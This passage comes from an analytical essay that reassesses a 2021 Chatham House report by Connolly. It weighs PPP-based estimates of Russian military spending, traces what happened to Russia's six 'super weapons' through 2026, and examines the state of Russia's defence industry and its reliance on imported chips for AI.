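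The $60 billion in the CNA study is already close to SIPRI's broader total, so nearly all of the increase to between $150 billion and $180 billion comes from adjusting for prices. The definition of military spending matters more for Kofman and Connolly's figure of about $200 billion, which allows for hidden spending that they do not itemise. UK Defence Journal suggests that some analysts might reach $200 billion by adding border forces and the National Guard, and rightly notes that other countries' budgets would then have to be counted the same way. SIPRI's total already includes both forces, so adding them would count them twice.

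### Criticism of the method

SIPRI publishes market-rate figures for several reasons. PPP rates are statistical estimates based on a basket of goods and services from the whole economy, some of which people cannot buy in every country, and there is no standard index for military goods. Secrecy adds to the uncertainty. The Peace Research Institute Oslo's *SIPRI says that Russia keeps cutting its military spending* describes applying PPP to Russia's defence budget as "very rough". Even so, SIPRI accepts that the Russian military's costs are lower. A Russian lieutenant colonel earned about $1,330 a month in 2019, while a British captain, two ranks below, earned more than $4,000.

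The economist Peter Robertson raised a more specific problem in a 2021 column for VoxEU, an economic policy website. An ordinary PPP rate reflects average prices across an economy, but the price of a missile may have little to do with local wages, so the method could overstate what a country's procurement budget buys. He therefore built a separate rate for military spending that compares soldiers' pay (adjusted for skill), equipment prices and operating costs, and weights each by its share of the budget.

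His estimate of Russia's real military spending is about 20 per cent higher than the ordinary PPP estimate, which supports Connolly. *The Real Military Balance* (Robertson 2022), a study of 59 countries, also finds that the ordinary estimate is too low for Russia. Raising SIPRI's $166 billion by 20 per cent would give about $200 billion. He cautions that his data are highly aggregated, and that spending measures what goes into an army, not how well it fights.

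Kofman and Connolly had criticised the market-rate figures of the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), which has since moved towards their approach. Its *Military Expenditure* (2022) includes a chapter on PPP conversions. In February 2025 the institute put Russia's 2024 military spending at $145.9 billion at market rates and $462 billion at PPP (The Moscow Times, 2025).

### What the estimate means for AI

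Edmonds and colleagues suggest using PPP to assess Russian state spending on AI, particularly for programmes that do not rely on foreign technology, labour or components. An invented example shows that this qualification makes a large difference.

Suppose Russia spends the equivalent of $100 million, at market exchange rates, on a military AI programme, and that this money buys 2.5 times as much in Russia as it would in America. If everything the programme needs is Russian, it is worth $250 million in American terms. But if 60 per cent of the money goes on imports, such as advanced chips, that $60 million buys only $60 million worth of goods. The other $40 million, spent in Russia, is worth $100 million, so the programme is worth $160 million in total, and the apparent advantage falls from $150 million to $60 million.

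Kofman and Connolly argue that sanctions and the break with Ukraine's defence industry had made Russian arms makers more self-sufficient, and PPP therefore more suitable. This is reasonable for tanks and artillery but harder to apply to AI, given what Konaev writes about semiconductors. Salaries also complicate the use of PPP for AI. Edmonds and colleagues describe trained specialists leaving Russia for better-paid jobs abroad, and employers may have to pay closer to foreign wages to keep them. Robertson's higher figure for Russia doesn't help here either, since it partly reflects the low pay of ordinary soldiers.

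Connolly's estimate also does not affect most of the evidence that Russia is weak in AI. Konaev notes that Russia spends less than the United States or China on research and development, both in total and as a share of GDP. Using PPP would narrow the gap in total spending, but it would not change the shares of GDP, because research spending and GDP are both measured in roubles and the exchange rate cancels out. It also would not change her count of machine-learning papers, which does not involve money.

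## How was the report received, and how have Connolly's claims held up?

Connolly was right that the new weapons would not change the nuclear balance, but he relied too much on official Russian dates. Russia has used the Kinzhal and Tsirkon against fixed targets in Ukraine, much as he expected. He also thought Russia might come to depend less on nuclear threats, but it has not. His praise for the Russian arms industry needs the most revision.

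### Reception

Only one outside use of the report is known. The available record does not cover Russian reactions, parliamentary papers or academic citations, so it is unclear how widely the report was read. The CNA study did receive a review, by Hildebrandt in *SIRIUS*, the year it came out.

The only known use of the Chatham House report is in *Vulnerability Assessment of Russian Systems Using Chinese Microelectronics*, a table on Riddle, a website about Russian affairs. The table rates 35 Russian weapons and components by whether they contain Chinese microchips and whether an opponent could exploit them. A note credits the list to the report. The list includes all six weapons Connolly covered, as well as thirteen ground robots and a group of anti-satellite and jamming systems, which fall under Bendett's and Podvig's subjects.

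The table uses Connolly's list of weapons but not his analysis. It classes the Tsirkon as a hypersonic cruise missile, a description he doubted. Its ratings for the missiles are also very general. It lists the Sarmat, Avangard, Poseidon and Kinzhal as "likely" containing Chinese chips, and gives the same possible weakness, a hidden back door in commercial parts, for all six weapons.

Connolly's economic work is easier to trace. *Russia's struggle to modernize its military industry* (Boulègue, 2025) cites both the 2018 paper on the armament programme and Connolly's 2023 chapter on the defence industry. But Boulègue edited the 2021 report and co-wrote the 2018 paper, so his citations are poor evidence of interest beyond Connolly's colleagues.

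### The six weapons since 2021

*Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest recent account of the weapons, combining official statements with satellite images up to March 2026. *What happened to Putin's six nuclear super weapons?* (Cole, 2026) covers events up to late November.

| Weapon | In Connolly's chapter, 2021 | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
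| Sarmat | Due in service in 2022 | Two successful flight tests; first missile possibly in its silo by June 2026 |
| Avangard | Two regiments hoped for by the end of 2027 | Two regiments, the second perhaps not fully operational |
| Poseidon | First carrier submarine due to start sea trials | Tested in October 2025; not operational in March 2026 |
| Burevestnik | Possibly in serious trouble | First apparent long flight in October 2025; suspected base unfinished |
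| Kinzhal | Service status not discussed | In use against Ukraine |
| Tsirkon | Tested only from one frigate | In use against Ukraine since February 2024 |

Connolly was most clearly wrong about the Sarmat missile. He repeated the date given by the commander of the Strategic Missile Forces, although the programme was already late. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), Russia planned three test launches for 2021, cut them to one and then postponed that one until 2022. The first flight, in April 2022, succeeded. US officials think a test in February 2023 failed, and in September 2024 another failure badly damaged the test silo at Plesetsk. Another launch failed in November 2025.

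The second success came on 12 May 2026. The Moscow Times' *Russia Slates Sarmat ICBM Deployment for Late 2026* (2026) reported that the same commander, Sergei Karakayev, then told Putin the first regiment would be in place at Uzhur in Siberia by the end of the year. That would be four years after the date in Connolly's chapter and eight years after the original target of 2018.

Russia may be about to meet this latest date. *Satellite photos reveal Russia's "Satan II" nuke may have entered service* (Shoaib, 2026) describes an analysis by the International Institute for Strategic Studies of a silo at Uzhur in June. The images show a loading vehicle with its platform raised and no missile section on it, what looks like a removed protective cover, and a crane of the kind Russia has used to install warheads. This is good circumstantial evidence, but the missile is not visible. Russia has previously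 put ICBMs into service after three successful tests, and the Sarmat has two confirmed ones.

Even if Russia put the missile on duty, its most striking claimed features, a range of 18,000 km and an approach over the South Pole, would remain untested. The May launch demonstrated neither, because it ended at the Kura test range in Kamchatka. Russia is building a test ground at Severo-Yeniseysky, where Connolly said crews were preparing flight tests in early 2021. Kristensen and colleagues see no sign that Russia has used the site.

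The Avangard is much closer to the plan. The first regiment finished re-equipping in December 2021 and the second reportedly did so in December 2023, four years ahead of the target Connolly reported. But construction around the second was still under way in March 2026, and Cole notes that nobody outside Russia has verified the glide vehicle's speed or readiness for combat. The Avangard's future also depends on the delayed Sarmat, which should eventually replace the old SS-19 missiles that carry the glide vehicle.

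Connolly was sceptical about the Burevestnik, and most of the missile's record supports him. Cole cites the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, which counted at least 13 tests since 2016 with only two partial successes. An accident at Nyonoksa in 2019, during an attempt to recover a missile lost at sea, killed five scientists and two soldiers. But the flight of 21 October 2025 appears to have been a long one, which makes it harder to argue that Russia had failed to build a working nuclear engine. A suspected launch site near Vologda, with nine pads beside a nuclear warhead store, also suggests that Russia means to deploy the missile, though only four of the site's nine launcher garages were finished by March 2026.

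The Poseidon's first submarine, the Belgorod, joined the navy in July 2022. Its crew reportedly abandoned a test of the weapon that November, and Russia tested it again in October 2025. Putin announced on 4 November 2025 that both nuclear-powered weapons were ready for deployment. Weeks later he told a Defence Ministry meeting that work to "perfect" them would continue, according to Starchak (2026) in *For Putin, Increasing Russia's Nuclear Threat Matters More Than the Triad's Modernization*. The second statement is more believable because it fits the slow progress of the submarines, including the Khabarovsk, which was due in 2021 but launched only in November 2025.

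### Has the nuclear balance changed?

These weapons have not upset the strategic balance, partly because, as Connolly argued, Russia's older missiles could already reach the United States. Kristensen and colleagues expect the Sarmat to carry about the same load as the missile it replaces, up to ten warheads plus devices to help them get through defences. They suspect its very long range is more useful for publicity than in war.

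The Sarmat's delay has created a problem that Connolly did not consider. About 40 Soviet-era Voevoda missiles, which can together carry up to 400 warheads, are near the end of their service lives. Their makers were in Ukraine and cut ties with Russia in 2014. Starchak argues that Russia has lacked a technically ready heavy missile for more than seven years, because the last test launch to extend the Voevoda's service life, in 2013, added only five years. That may be too strong, as Kristensen and colleagues still count the missiles as part of the force. Even so, the Voevoda's age makes the Sarmat more important as a replacement than as a "super weapon".

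### What the war shows about Kinzhal and Tsirkon

Russia says it fired Kinzhals in the first weeks of the 2022 invasion, and it has used them repeatedly since. Russia first used the Tsirkon on 7 February 2024. The following month it launched two from land at Kyiv, aiming at what Cole calls decision-making centres. Gerasimov had named such targets in the speech on which Connolly based his reading of Russian plans. Connolly described the Tsirkon as ship-launched, so its use from land makes it more flexible than his chapter suggests.

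The attacks on Kyiv fit Connolly's distinction between fixed and moving targets, but they test only the part about fixed targets. Ukraine has no aircraft carrier, so strikes on land cannot show whether Russia could find and follow one. Connolly may still be right that the kill chain was underdeveloped, but the combat record so far does not confirm it.

Ukraine says it has intercepted Kinzhal missiles, which Russia had called impossible to intercept. One interception is enough to disprove Russia's claim, but the interception rate matters far more for defending an airfield. Connolly never called the missiles unstoppable, but he assumed that their speed was most valuable against fixed targets, and successful interceptions reduce that value.

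Connolly probably overstated the Kinzhal's reach. He gave it as 2,000 km from the point of release, but Kristensen and colleagues explain that this figure adds the aircraft's combat range to the missile's own. Their reading is more plausible, since the closely related Iskander flies about 350 km when launched from the ground. If they are right, the aircraft would have to get much closer to its target than Connolly's figure implies. It also cannot carry air-to-air missiles along with a Kinzhal, so it needs other fighters to protect it.

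Connolly's advice on countering such weapons concentrates on sensors, command and communications, and omits attacking the missiles and launchers themselves. In March 2026 Ukrainian intelligence reported that a strike in Crimea had destroyed two Tsirkons and a launcher and damaged a second launcher. If the report is accurate, Ukraine destroyed those missiles without having to disable the network that guides them.

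### Did Russia move away from nuclear deterrence?

Connolly ranked these two missiles above the rest because they might let Russia deter its enemies without nuclear weapons. This was his most important prediction, and later events count against it. Russia has fired large numbers of conventional precision missiles at Ukraine, but Putin and other officials have continued to issue nuclear warnings.

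Russia has also widened its official conditions for using nuclear weapons. Its 2020 policy allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack that put "the very existence of the state" in jeopardy. The 2024 version requires only a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. It is unclear whether military plans changed with the wording. In November 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, wrote that massive non-nuclear attacks could make a preventive Russian nuclear strike possible.

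Russia's stock of short-range nuclear weapons has not grown as the US military predicted in 2020, but Russia hasn't replaced these weapons with conventional missiles either. Kristensen and colleagues estimate, with low confidence, that Russia has about 1,794 of these warheads. They expect Russia's heavy conventional losses in Ukraine to make the warheads at least as important to it as before. Connolly was writing before those losses, and his argument depended on Russia having conventional forces strong enough to deter by themselves.

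### The bargaining chips

New START expired in early February 2026 without a successor, and Russia still had both weapons that Connolly thought it might trade away. Russia had suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. In September 2025 Putin offered to respect the treaty's main limits for a year after it expired. The United States rejected the offer, and one US official called the treaty a "bad deal".

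Putin's offer concerned those existing limits, not the new weapons. A month later, Russia tested both the Burevestnik and the Poseidon, and Putin then gave awards to the scientists behind them. Connolly had only suggested a trade as a possibility, so this doesn't prove him wrong. But after two tests that it presented as successes, Russia would probably want more in return for giving the weapons up than he assumed.

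### Is the arms industry as inventive as he thought?

The record of the six weapons supports part of Connolly's case. The Avangard and Kinzhal, which reached units soonest, rely heavily on existing missiles or aircraft, the kind of shortcut he admired. The Oreshnik, an intermediate-range missile that Russia first fired at Ukraine in November 2024, is another example. According to the Pentagon, it is based on the Rubezh, the missile whose purchase Russia had reportedly frozen to pay for the Avangard.

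Russia has done much worse where it had to replace lost skills. Starchak writes that after the break with Ukrainian designers and suppliers, work on the Sarmat heavy missile had to start almost from scratch, with repeated mistakes and delays. The Krasmash plant, which makes the missile, received 18 billion roubles for the programme in 2015 and was supposed to be completely modernised by 2019, but it still isn't. Starchak thinks deploying even 30 launchers could take about ten years.

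This also weakens Connolly's argument that Russia could sustain its pace of innovation because it could afford to. Krasmash received funding but did not get a finished factory or reliable parts. Sergey Ivanov, whose comments on cost Connolly used, complained in 2006 that the Sevmash shipyard took five years to build a submarine instead of three. Starchak reports that, after heavy investment, it takes seven years to build a Borei-class missile submarine. Sanctions have made the problem worse because Sevmash cannot find substitutes for some imported components.

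Edmonds and colleagues had identified this weakness in the CNA study, judging Russia good at prototypes and poor at serial production. Their distinction explains the later record better than Connolly's general praise does, because a design bureau can produce one impressive missile for a test, but supplying a regiment requires a factory that can make the same missile repeatedly.

Boulègue goes further and describes an industry in "regression". He expects simpler and slower production, lower quality and "innovation stagnation", with factories relying on Soviet designs and research. A programme was meant to replace 85 per cent of imported components by 2025, a target that even the Kremlin recognised was impossible. He finds that the programme has failed in most sectors, with exceptions such as drones and some artillery ammunition.

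He also separates the state's finances from those of its suppliers. Defence spending was due to reach 6.3 per cent of GDP in 2025, yet many arms firms were in debt. The government does not pay for its orders in advance, so firms have to borrow, and they complain that its payments do not cover production costs and interest. Connolly looked mainly at whether the state could pay for research, which is a poor guide to whether a factory can invest in new machinery.

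Connolly's later work seems to fit the evidence on output better than the evidence on invention. In October 2022 he and his CNAS co-authors warned that it was too soon to dismiss Russia. Boulègue cites Connolly's 2023 chapter in a CNAS report on Russian vulnerabilities for the point that some plants had adapted to raise production. Evidence from aircraft manufacturing supports this. Production of the Su-34, an established fighter-bomber, rose to more than 30 a year after a ministerial request in 2023, although losses in Ukraine kept the fleet from growing. By contrast, Russia produces about one and a half Tu-160M strategic bombers a year and has struggled to make the modernised engine they need.

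Boulègue's conclusion is less bleak than the word "regression" suggests, because he thinks the industry can go on making weapons that are "good enough" to threaten Ukraine and NATO. He and Connolly can both be right if Russia is producing more of the weapons it already knows how to make while falling behind on new ones. That is still clearly worse than the steady stream of new designs that Connolly described in 2021.

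### The AI remarks

The Poseidon, which Connolly thought might lead to autonomous undersea warfare, is still not operational. Its known trials tested propulsion and launch from a submarine, and they provide no evidence that it can make complex decisions alone. The Rubin design bureau has shown a concept for a future missile submarine, the Arktur, that could carry an uncrewed underwater vehicle, and the bureau's director promises a focus on "robotics". Russia would not start replacing its current Borei submarines with the Arktur until after about 2037.

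His other remark, that the industry regularly produces systems using AI, was too general to test. The evidence on hardware is more relevant to Konaev's emphasis on Russia's reliance on foreign semiconductor equipment. Boulègue identifies China as the largest supplier of Russia's high-tech imports, including semiconductors, and notes that Russia also gets Western components through third countries. He adds that the more advanced a Russian weapon is, the more its production generally depends on imports. The Riddle table lists seven of the thirteen ground robots, including the Uran-9 that failed in Syria, as "likely" containing Chinese chips.

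This fits Konaev's view that Russia can use AI without leading in it, because Russia can buy chips it cannot make. It does not settle her larger claim about the military value of AI, since a chip in a robot does not show that the robot uses AI or fights better as a result.
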